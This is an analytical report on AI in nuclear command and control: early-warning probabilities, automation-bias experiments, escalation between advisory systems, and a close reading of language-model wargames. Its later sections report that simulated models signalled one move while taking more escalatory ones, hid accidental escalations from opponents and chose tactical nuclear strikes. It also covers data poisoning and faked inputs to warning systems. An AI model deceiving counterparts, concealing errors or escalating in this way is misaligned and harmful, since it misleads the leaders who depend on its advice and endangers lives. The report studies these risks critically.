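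AI could also influence nuclear planning through war games. The workshop summary lists training, simulation, war gaming and intelligence as areas adjacent to NC3 that "might be ripe" for AI, including language models, though it adds that nobody understands the risks well. If a model plays the adversary in a hundred exercises and always backs down after a limited strike, planners may come to expect the same of the real adversary and build that expectation into the war plan, even though none of the model's output appears there.

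Conventional planning can also change the nuclear plan directly. Vaddi describes a mobile missile launcher hidden in a forest, which the United States might have to hit with two or three nuclear weapons if its information is out of date. A conventional weapon already circling nearby could destroy the launcher sooner, so planners would no longer need to reserve nuclear weapons for it. An AI tool that assigns conventional weapons to targets would then affect the president's nuclear options. Vaddi presents this as a benefit, since it might allow a smaller arsenal, but an error in a conventional planning tool could then leave a gap in a nuclear plan.

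Finally, AI may enter NC3 without anyone deciding to add it. The workshop's background paper points out that as ordinary computing comes to depend on AI for basic functions, AI may gradually become part of core nuclear systems. For example, a software update could bring AI into an office that had decided against using it.

### Finding missiles before they launch

"Left of launch" is a military term for stopping a missile before it takes off, which is to the left of the launch on a timeline. It covers cyberattacks and sabotage as well as air or missile strikes on launchers. The New Republic traces the first public use of the term to a 2014 memo between the chiefs of the US Army and Navy. In 2019, a government review included attacks on launchers as part of missile defence. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected at the time that this amounted to a first-strike capability,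 and that Russia and China would not accept that it was defensive.

The magazine argues that AI is increasingly part of the systems that predict a nuclear launch and identify what to disable. If so, this would be one of the most consequential forms of strategic AI, because a leader would have to decide whether to attack first after software predicted that an enemy was about to fire.

Most of the evidence about AI concerns one company, Rhombus Power, which won a $200 million Air Force contract to provide an AI platform for "strategic decision making". A trade publication reported in 2024 that the company tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client, and that its product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who advises the company, wrote that it had predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than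 the US national security apparatus did.

The contract shows that the Air Force is paying for strategic prediction. That anyone uses the product to prepare a strike on nuclear missiles is an inference, which the other evidence neither confirms nor rules out. Tracking launches is different from predicting them, and McChrystal has a stake in the company's reputation. The 78 percent accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing what was predicted and who judged the results.

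Such a figure can also be badly misleading for rare events. Suppose a program checks 100 launchers every day for 100 days, and crews are preparing to fire during 10 of those 10,000 checks. If the program is right 78 percent of the time, whether or not a launch is coming, it will catch about 8 of the 10 and raise about 2,200 false alarms. Engineers could tune it to raise fewer false alarms, but it would then miss more real launches. Rhombus has not claimed this performance for missile warnings, and the example only shows why an overall success rate cannot justify a pre-emptive strike.

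The company's officials told Politico that the software had helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that someone could have mistaken for nuclear preparations. This is a seller's account of its own product, but the point is reasonable, because a system that watches launchers can show when nothing is happening, and leaders in a crisis may need to know that.

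Even without confirmation, other states such as China and Russia have to plan for what the United States might be able to do, and the $200 million contract is public. Saalman cites a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which argued that AI reconnaissance had increased Chinese and Russian fears that the United States would track their mobile launchers. The report also predicted that decision-makers would come under more pressure to strike first.

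### China

China publishes principles more readily than details. In a November 2025 white paper, it described building up strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response for its nuclear forces, but the passage Saalman quotes does not connect any of this to AI. Saalman herself infers that AI would help the missile forces sift data and send timely analysis.

She marks uncertainty carefully in her survey, writing that the H-6N bomber "may" have automated decision aids and that AI "would" enhance the DF-26 missile's ability to hit moving ships. The Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on AI that predicts the path of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre on the way to their targets. This work is the closest to strategic AI, since a predicted path indicates what an attack is aimed at, but it is a research project and not a working warning system.

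Contracts are also easy to misread. In 2020 China's Strategic Support Force reportedly bought an AI "early warning platform" from EverSec. The platform detects cyber threats, although its name suggests missile warning. Other orders were for a multilingual text-processing system and software for building machine-learning models. Both could support intelligence work of any kind, nuclear or not.

The best-documented military uses of language models are in supporting roles. The South China Morning Post reported in 2025 that the People's Liberation Army was using DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, for non-combat support. Researchers had earlier connected an experimental military AI to two commercial models, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach it about unpredictable human opponents. Neither report describes the use of a language model in nuclear command. In Saltini's 2023 study, Chinese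 analysts considered AI too immature to support nuclear decisions but expected it to be useful for them eventually.

### Russia, Britain and France

Saltini's study is the most useful guide to the other recognised nuclear powers, though it dates from November 2023. The European Leadership Network, the think tank that ran the project, commissioned non-governmental experts to compile bibliographies of the Chinese, French, Russian and British literature. The American entries come from separate research in open documents. The table shows whether she found official sources discussing each function or only experts.

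| Function | United States | Britain | France | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Official | Experts only | Official | Official | Experts only |
| Intelligence and surveillance | Official | Official | Official | Experts only | Experts only |
| Decision support and command | Official | Official | Official | Official | Experts only |
| Targeting and delivery | Official | Official | Official | Official | Experts only |
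| Secure communications | Official | Experts only | Official | Experts only | Experts only |

"Official" in the table means that a government has expressed interest in the function, often for its armed forces in general, not that AI performs the function in a nuclear system. Some entries are even weaker. For example, the Chinese entry on early warning records only that improving early warning is important.

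Russia is the only state with no official source for any function. Russian experts have described some current uses, including video surveillance, protecting mobile and stationary sites and patrol routes, and supporting daily activities and combat management. Because these claims come from experts and not the Russian state, they support only an inference that Russia uses AI in these ways. The experts also discussed using AI to plan retaliation and perhaps to send launch orders semi-automatically, a role similar to Perimeter's. Some Russian analysts want AI throughout the command structure, while others worry that even limited uses could make a crisis less stable.

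British official sources describe AI as a help to planning and better-informed decisions, but do not explicitly link it to nuclear weapons. Saltini inferred from Britain's nuclear posture that it was likely to find AI useful for decision support, early warning and communication with its patrolling submarines. She says France is similarly quiet because its officials regarded the technology as too immature for nuclear doctrine and because French public debate about deterrence is traditionally conservative. The main French concern was other nuclear states relying too heavily on AI.

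### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

India's only confirmed use of AI connected to its nuclear forces is in missile production, not in advising on decisions. In February 2025 the director of its missile laboratory said the laboratory was using AI to streamline production, including of the Agni and Prithvi missiles. India's French-built Rafale jets, which can carry nuclear weapons, have an AI processor for aerial images. The processor could speed up reconnaissance before a decision, but the jets also fly conventional missions.

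Indian officials say almost nothing about AI in nuclear command. A 2022 government report on AI in defence covers topics from logistics to autonomous weapons but does not contain the word "nuclear". Saalman says that Indian envoys to the United Nations refused to discuss the connection between AI and nuclear weapons with her. She suggests that India's work on language models and threat prediction could have applications in nuclear planning, but she does not report a programme to develop them.

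The two most systematic surveys, Saalman's and Saltini's, don't cover Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, three of the nine nuclear-armed states. Israel's use of AI in conventional war is well known because of Lavender and the Iran campaign. That is poor evidence of its nuclear practice, since a military can automate target lists for a daily air war and still keep its nuclear command small and manual. Pakistan and North Korea appear in the claims about Rhombus only as countries whose missiles or bases the software monitors.

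Rivals may fill these gaps with guesses. The workshop participants warned that a state could assume the worst about an adversary, such as that it had connected automated launch to its early warning sensors. They also heard that China and the United States each assume the other is pursuing nuclear uses of AI that could harm them. A government that keeps a modest maintenance tool secret may therefore face an opponent preparing for something much more dangerous.

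## How can advice change a decision that a human still makes?

An AI adviser can change a leader's decision by changing what the leader believes about a crisis, which options the leader sees, or how much time there is to compare them. Most experiments in military settings have tested whether people trust a machine's answer too much or too little. Evidence for the other ways advice can change a decision comes mainly from probability calculations, past false alarms and inferences from how military staffs prepare decisions.

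### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to miss what the machine doesn't flag. It can develop slowly, as users who have seen a system give good answers for months check it less and then miss the evidence that a new answer is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research in which people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is a problem for missile warning, where a system might work well for years before its output matters.

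People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice when they have good reason to follow it. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, had finished testing, and was right.

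Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20% of the time, people in the middle about 25%, and people with the most about 16%. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI trust it before they have learned where it fails. The differences between these groups are not large. Switching was also often right, because the advice was often correct. People who had done badly in the practice rounds relied more on the AI, which is sensible if they knew they were bad at the task.

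In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. Of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the comparison group in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the other group, after statistical adjustment for differences such as practice scores.

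Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion looks too strong. The number of trials they analysed is close to the total number of easy rounds with an AI adviser, so the 45% seems to include participants who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The difference between the groups in following wrong advice is more reliable, but the cadets were volunteers from one course, and the public had taken the test three years earlier. The experiment also couldn't test what happens when a machine fails to raise an alert.

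In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated the difference. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, says they found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. One limitation is that the study compares two sources, so someone who approved bad targets from both humans and machines would not appear biased towards machines.

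These results are hard to reconcile with the accounts of Israeli insiders, who described 20-second reviews of the targets Lavender marked. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong, and that commanders' use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence they had chosen to accept. But people may also be more careful in an experiment than after weeks of approving strikes. The Australian Army Research Centre ran realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and found that people may sometimes give an AI's data no weight.

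### From cadets to heads of state

Horowitz and Kahn chose aircraft identification partly because fairly junior personnel would do it, rather than White House elites. A president might trust AI more or less than the study's participants did. The Israeli results suggest that people become warier of a machine as the possible harm increases, and a nuclear launch could do more harm than any air strike. But in Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants who were bad at the task relied more on the AI, and no president has experience responding to a real nuclear attack.

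Whether the president knows that a machine is involved may matter more. The Israeli participants knew when a recommendation came from software, so they could distrust it. If an assessment included unmarked machine-written sentences, the president wouldn't know to distrust them, and only the analyst who first saw the output could do so.

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in strategic deliberations. They trusted it more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise, and when it came with some human control and international oversight. These officers are much closer than cadets to the people who brief a president. But the survey measured their attitudes to hypothetical systems, not how they would act during a real alarm.

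The experiments give good reason to doubt that officers will approve whatever a machine suggests. They don't measure how often heads of state would err, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

### Less time to question the output

General Cotton hoped that software would cut the preparation of options from hours to minutes. Staff could use the time saved to check the options, but they may instead be given a shorter deadline, because a rival may be working just as fast and because a staff that can answer in minutes will soon be expected to. Automation can also remove people who might have noticed a mistake.

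Kahn and colleagues report that in conventional targeting, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, software that grew out of Project Maven, to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Most of those staff probably moved information rather than challenging targets, so scrutiny probably fell by less than the headcount did. Still, far fewer people now see the evidence before a commander does. In the war against Iran, the same system reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

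*When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that human judgement risks becoming procedural when machines produce recommendations faster than people can question them. This is a plausible argument rather than a measurement, and faster analysis could also give a leader more time to think if the deadline stayed the same. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, propose adding "epistemic friction" to such software, meaning features that prompt operators to reflect on a recommendation before accepting it. Like the slower interfaces that Amoroso and colleagues want, these features use up time.

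### Which options appear, and in what order

Software that proposes military options has to compare them somehow. A very simple program might use this formula:

score = military effect − *w* × escalation risk

Suppose a system scores each option by taking its military effect and subtracting *w* times its escalation risk, where *w* sets how much escalation matters. A missile strike has an effect of 9 and a risk of 8, while a naval alert has an effect of 4 and a risk of 2. If *w* is 0.5, the strike scores 5 and the alert 3, so the strike ranks first. If *w* is 1, the strike scores 1 and the alert 2, so the alert ranks first. The president sees the ranking but probably not *w* or who chose it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing "elements of judgment deeper into the system", and *w* is a small example. A language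 model has no single number like this to inspect, although its training can produce similar preferences. Payne found systematic differences between models in simulated nuclear crises, so the options a leader sees may depend partly on which company supplied the model.

The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) gives a hypothetical nuclear example of such a fault. Early in a war between two nuclear-armed states, one side plans limited strikes on the other's conventional forces. Human staff would presumably check whether any target also serves the enemy's nuclear forces, since hitting it could look like the start of a nuclear first strike. Software with poor code or incomplete training data might give this risk too little weight and recommend hitting nuclear command facilities. The enemy would not see the attack as limited, even though the leader who chose it would.

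AI can also add options that staff wouldn't have had time to prepare. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that limited capacity has restrained armies, because the law permits them to attack lawful targets but doesn't oblige them to. Software that finds targets much faster weakens that restraint. The same could happen with decisions to start a war. A government that needs three days to plan a strike can change its mind during that time, and having a plan ready within an hour removes that delay. This argument is theoretical, as Shereshevsky says. The experiments with aircraft and air strikes don't test it either, because participants considered one recommendation at a time instead of choosing among several.

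### A clean summary of poor data

Intelligence reports are full of qualifications such as "probably" and "according to one source". A summary has to leave things out, and qualifications are easy to drop because sentences read better without them. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a rival's missiles have left their base, a 70% chance that they are carrying nuclear warheads, and a 70% chance that their crews have orders to fire. If these claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. A summary without the qualifications might read "nuclear-armed missiles have deployed with orders to fire", which is probably false even though each claim in it is probably true.

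Human analysts make this mistake too, but advice from AI may also carry authority it hasn't earned. Erskine and Miller worry that people increasingly perceive language models as human, and so assume their output comes from reasoning and even ethical deliberation. Leaders might then defer to it more readily, or imagine that the machine can share the responsibility.

A numerical score can be misleading. The Arms Control Association warns that a program trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks might learn warning signs that mean little in reality. It could then mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one and report a precise probability of a nuclear attack.

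Explaining an output should help, and in the Israeli experiments explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But Kahn and colleagues note that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A head of state with only a few minutes to read may well get an explanation that is too simple.

### What an alarm is worth

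The probability that a warning system's alarm is real depends partly on how likely an attack was beforehand. A leader who hears that the system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time may overlook this and conclude that an alarm is almost certainly real. These figures are illustrative.

Suppose there are 10 million occasions on which the system must judge whether an attack is under way, with a real attack on 1 in every 100,000. The system detects 99 of the 100 attacks and gives about 10,000 false alarms on the other 9,999,900 occasions. So only 99 of the roughly 10,100 alarms, or about 1%, are real.

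If the chance of attack in a severe crisis were 1 in 100, 10,000 such occasions would again include 100 attacks and 99 correct alarms, but only about 10 false ones. An alarm would then mean a 91% chance of attack.

The general rule is that an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (0.99 / 0.001)

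The multiplier is 990 in both cases. Only the leader's belief before the alarm differs, and much of that belief comes from intelligence. A summary that omits evidence of an exercise could lead a leader to think the chance of attack is 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 100,000. The leader would then treat an alarm as 91% likely to be real when the true figure is 1%.

Nobody knows the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day, and no president is likely to do this calculation in a crisis. But anyone who responds to an alarm has to judge how plausible an attack was before it sounded.

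### A second channel that repeats the first

Warning systems use a second kind of sensor to confirm alarms independently, largely because of this problem. Suppose the first example had a second channel that was as accurate as the first and made its errors independently. It would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms but only about 10 of the 10,000 false ones. If both channels raised an alarm, the chance of an attack would be 91%, even though attacks are very rare.

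The benefit disappears quickly if the channels share errors. The table keeps the prior chance of attack at 1 in 100,000.

| Evidence | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One channel gives an alarm | About 1% |
| A fully independent second channel agrees | About 91% |
| The second channel agrees but copies 1 in 100 of the first one's false alarms | About 47% |
| The second channel agrees but copies 1 in 10 of them | About 9% |
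| The second channel agrees but copies all of them | About 1% |

Two channels can disagree often enough in tests to seem independent, yet share enough errors that their agreement is nearly worthless as evidence.

AI can cause separate warning systems to make the same error. A satellite and a radar work on different physical principles, but both could be misread in the same way if one program interprets their data, or if two programs learned from the same simulated attacks. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Pathfinder, a NORAD system that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors in one picture. Previously the data stayed in separate systems and NORAD couldn't see the whole. Pathfinder has helped operators assess threats faster, but a fault in the software that combines the data could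 affect everyone who looks at the picture, so officers also need access to the separate sensor reports.

Human advisers can share errors in the same way. Erskine and Miller describe agreements in late 2024 through which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI offered their models for American defence and national security work. With so few suppliers, several agencies could easily use the same model. If three agencies ask one model to interpret the same intercepted message and all three report that war is coming, their agreement does not independently confirm the interpretation.

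### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The data came from a simulated attack that had got into the live warning system during testing. Fighter aircraft took off. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no missiles, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false.

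On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five missiles launched from the United States. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. He later explained that an American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he didn't fully trust the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launch. Much of the detail comes from interviews he gave years afterwards.

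On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket off Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. It was a research rocket sent to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice hadn't reached the radar crew. Further tracking showed the rocket was not heading for Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Specialists disagree about how dangerous the alarm was.

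In each case, people had information that the original error had not corrupted. In 1979 it was the direct reports from the sensors, in 1983 Petrov's knowledge of how a war would probably start, and in 1995 the rest of the rocket's flight. Petrov also made a rough base-rate judgement, because he thought a five-missile attack was so unlikely that a satellite alarm could not make it credible. He would have been wrong if the Americans had launched a small strike.

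The three alarms are weaker evidence about AI, because none of them involved machine learning and better software might have prevented some of them. A classifier trained on images of sunlit clouds could perhaps have prevented the false alarm that Petrov had to judge. The 1979 alarm is more worrying, because an AI trained on simulated attacks might have been especially likely to classify that data as a real attack. Three successes also don't show how often people would catch such errors, since the world would look very different if they had missed one. Mishra and Reiner note that rule-based warning systems still send their detections to human operators for validation. Operators might find it harder to disagree with a newer system that had been right for 20 years and could explain its alarm in fluent prose.

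### Corrupted and faked inputs

The errors discussed so far are accidental, but an adversary could also cause errors deliberately. It could alter the data a model learns from, which is called data poisoning, or feed false information to a finished system. The Arms Control Association warns that such tampering could affect early warning and software that generates options. Tampering is hard to rule out because a model that behaves strangely may have been sabotaged or may just be unreliable.

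Faked material could also enter through ordinary intelligence work. A false video or a planted report might cause a language model to warn falsely that a rival is mobilising. Anyone trying this would usually have to plant false material in more than one source, which is another reason to keep sources separate. Leaders who suspect tampering might also dismiss a true warning.

The attacker could also be wrong about whether its sabotage worked. The Arms Control Association points out that a state may take risks it would otherwise avoid if it believes it has blinded its rival's warning system. If the sabotage has failed, the rival will see the attack coming and can respond.

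### Two systems reacting to each other

An advisory system may treat the other side's precautions as evidence of hostile intent. Norland's software detects Estrian missile units leaving their bases and recommends a higher alert. When Norland raises its alert, Estria's software recommends sending out more missiles. Each recommendation may be reasonable given the latest data, and each human who approves one may believe that the other side moved first.

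A simple model shows how much depends on the sensitivity of the software. Suppose each side raises its alert to level 1 because of the original dispute, and then adds a fraction *k* of the other side's level. If the two sides are alike and *k* is less than 1, both settle at this level:

alert level = 1 / (1 − *k*)

If *k* is 0.5, the two sides stop at level 2. If it is 0.9, they reach level 10, and if it is 1 or more, the level keeps rising until someone refuses a recommendation. Engineers who test only one side's software would miss this danger, because it depends on both systems. Human staffs can escalate in the same way, but software could make it happen faster, leaving less time for a phone call between the two sides.

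Knowing that the other side uses AI may also change decisions. Carnegie Endowment (2024) used an exercise about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan to explore how an AI adviser might affect decisions in the US National Security Council, and suggested that the effects could be greater if Washington knew its adversaries had similar technology. Some experimental evidence supports this. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, studied how AI affects military decisions in crises. A related talk at the Cato Institute described survey experiments in which the use of AI by friendly and rival forces alike significantly affected the decisions of American national security practitioners. For example, an officer might wonder whether a rival's aggressive move was ordered or caused by a software error.

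Much of this interaction would pass through non-nuclear command and control (C2) systems. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* asks how new technology in these systems could affect strategic stability, the condition in which no state expects a decisive advantage from striking first or escalating. RAND Europe did the research for the British foreign ministry and published it on 29 September 2026.

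RAND judges the current balance of trends to be "potentially destabilising". AI and better sensors can speed up operations and support decisions, but more connections also give an attacker more ways in and make commanders more dependent on data. Much of that data travels through commercial satellites, cloud services and undersea cables that armed forces don't control. Cyberattacks and jamming are relatively accessible and hard to trace, and RAND expects them to be better at disrupting an enemy's command than at controlling it. A state that centralises and automates its decisions may also misread one that distributes authority, and vice versa.

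A nuclear crisis could therefore begin with an attack on a non-nuclear system. Suppose a cyberattack disables a commercial satellite network during a conventional war. The advisory software loses half its data but keeps producing assessments, and nobody knows who was responsible or whether the links to the nuclear forces will fail next. RAND warns that uncertainty about whether command systems and the ability to retaliate would survive an attack can create incentives to strike first.

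These are judgements about trends, not measurements, and RAND also sees benefits. Resilient and distributed command systems can strengthen deterrence, and backups can limit the damage from disruption. RAND wants personnel to keep the skills to challenge a machine's output and to work without the machine when systems fail. Leaders who are confident that they could still give an order later have less reason to give it immediately.

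## What do language models recommend in simulated nuclear crises?

Language models often escalate in simulated crises, but how often they choose nuclear weapons depends heavily on how researchers build the simulation. In one tournament between models, at least one side reached the level of nuclear use in 20 of 21 games. In a much larger test of single decisions, models chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took part in both.

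### The 2024 experiments

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran a wargame that later researchers have reused. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), a single model played eight nations at once over 14 simulated days, and each nation chose daily from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. All five escalated early, and their later jumps in escalation were unpredictable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models rarely used nuclear weapons.

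GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those that scored well.

Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame about a US–China crisis. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the scenario. The game had no nuclear options, so it is only indirect evidence about nuclear advice, but unlike the later experiments described here, it included human players for comparison. Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues found that in military crisis simulations, rewording a prompt or running it again changed a model's decisions.

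### Payne's tournament

In February 2026, Payne set GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional superpowers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads and a small army. State Beta had 347 warheads, 140 divisions and a leader described in the prompt as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures.

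Each turn had three phases. The model first wrote an assessment of the crisis and of its opponent's credibility. It then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it chose a signal, which was its declared intention, and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides acted at the same time and saw each other's moves only afterwards.

The actions came from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from the 44 rungs that the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn described in 1965. The ladder runs from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Each option has a score between −95 and 1,000, but the models received only the verbal descriptions.

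The scoring in Payne's game favours escalation. The side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points wins the game. A threat to destroy cities counts for much less until one side has used a tactical nuclear weapon. Payne added that rule to distinguish threats from actual use, but it also gives a model a reason to fire the first tactical weapon. The game ends in mutual destruction only if both sides choose all-out war on the same turn.

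The simulation also includes accidents. Whenever a model chooses a nuclear-level action, even an announcement, the program has a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knows it was unintended. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts included a suggestion to consider disclosing accidents, but no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended.

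The models' signals were often misleading. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but in the middle of the escalation ladder, where the nuclear options begin, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall. Payne interprets such gaps as deliberate deception and quotes the models' private reasoning as evidence. That reasoning is weaker evidence than the measured gaps, because a model's written explanation may not reflect what produced its choice. Payne acknowledges this problem but thinks the reasoning does inform the decisions, partly because the models had to write it before choosing.

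Nuclear force rarely made the other side back down. In 28 cases, a model chose an action at or above the level of tactical nuclear use and the game continued for at least one more turn. The opponent de-escalated in four of them.

### What the 95% figure means

The paper gives the figure of 95% for two different findings. In the main results, it reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games. In a later discussion of the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons, it reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. The counts support both figures, though someone who has read only one passage could mistake the other for a misquotation.

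Each model took a side 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. The table converts Payne's percentages into the number of times each model reached a given level.

| Level reached, out of 14 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher (125+) | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher (450+) | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Strategic nuclear threat or higher (850+) | 9 | 4 | 5 |
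| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Both sides reached nuclear signalling in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and one side did in the other game. At least one side, but not necessarily both, reached the tactical threshold of 450 in 20 games. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself and neither side went beyond signalling.

In 20 of 21 games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use (450). That figure probably overstates how many games involved a nuclear strike, though most of the 20 probably did. Two of the rungs above 450 are threats, one that targets major cities and demands surrender and one that gives a final warning. Payne mentions three occasions on which a state made a strategic threat, apparently without anyone having used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games and nobody fired later, only 17 games (81%) involved a strike. Accidents may also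 inflate the figure, because a model that chose a nuclear threat at 350 could end up with a tactical strike at 450.

### Chosen and accidental all-out war

Only one of the three all-out attacks was deliberate. Gemini launched it on turn 4 of a scenario whose prompt said that the opponent was preparing a massive first strike and that failing to act first meant certain destruction.

GPT-5.2 reached the top rung, all-out war, twice, both times by accident. In one game it chose the final warning, one rung below. In the other it chose a campaign of tactical strikes, three rungs below, which it described as strictly limited to military targets in the disputed territory. Some of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text and appendices repeatedly say it did not. The jumps also fit the accident rule, which raises a move by one to three rungs.

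This difference between the models is real, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. If a side stops just one step short of all-out war, any accidental escalation would start that war.

### Deadlines

Nine of the games were open-ended, with only a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. In open-ended games, its median peak on the ladder was 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, the median was 900, which lies between the two strategic threats. It reached the tactical level in one of its six open-ended appearances and in all eight with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline.

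A deadline could matter because restraint keeps a losing side's other options open only while turns remain. In one game, GPT-5.2 was competing with another state for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get all of them. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that it had no future turn in which to recover, called nuclear use extremely dangerous, and chose a tactical nuclear strike, which won the game.

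Payne hypothesizes that RLHF gives a model a high threshold for escalation and that time pressure can overcome it. He acknowledges that he can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training details. A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-5.2 was just playing to win, since under the rules the side with less territory at the deadline would lose everything.

The effect of the deadline cannot be separated from the effect of the rest of the scenario, because the games with and without deadlines also differed in subject. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. The games with deadlines included a first-strike crisis, in which models were told that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and a threat to the regime's survival, in which they were told that all options must be considered. Payne acknowledges this, but thinks the models' behaviour was consistent enough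 across scenarios to suggest that time pressure was responsible. He also says that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario that had no enforced deadline. That would be better evidence, but his list of open-ended games includes no first-strike game.

### Concessions nobody made

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have taught models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

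The scoring is another possible explanation. A side that concedes while its opponent attacks loses territory and gets nothing in return, because the program cannot reward compromise. The scenario prompts also include warnings that backing down would lead allies to defect or rivals to attack. In a real crisis, both sides know that a concession can end the danger. Payne slightly understates the restraint the models showed. In 45 choices, or 6.9% of the total, a model picked "Return to Start Line", which means sending all its forces back to their positions before the crisis. The ladder counts that as the status quo, but a government at war would probably regard it as a major withdrawal.

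### A benchmark of single decisions

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, takes almost the opposite approach, with no opponent to beat and no score. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios based on published research about nuclear crises and arms control, and other experts reviewed them. Jensen and colleagues turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by putting different real countries in the decision-maker's role and adding sentences that change the framing. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, which produced 380,560 responses.

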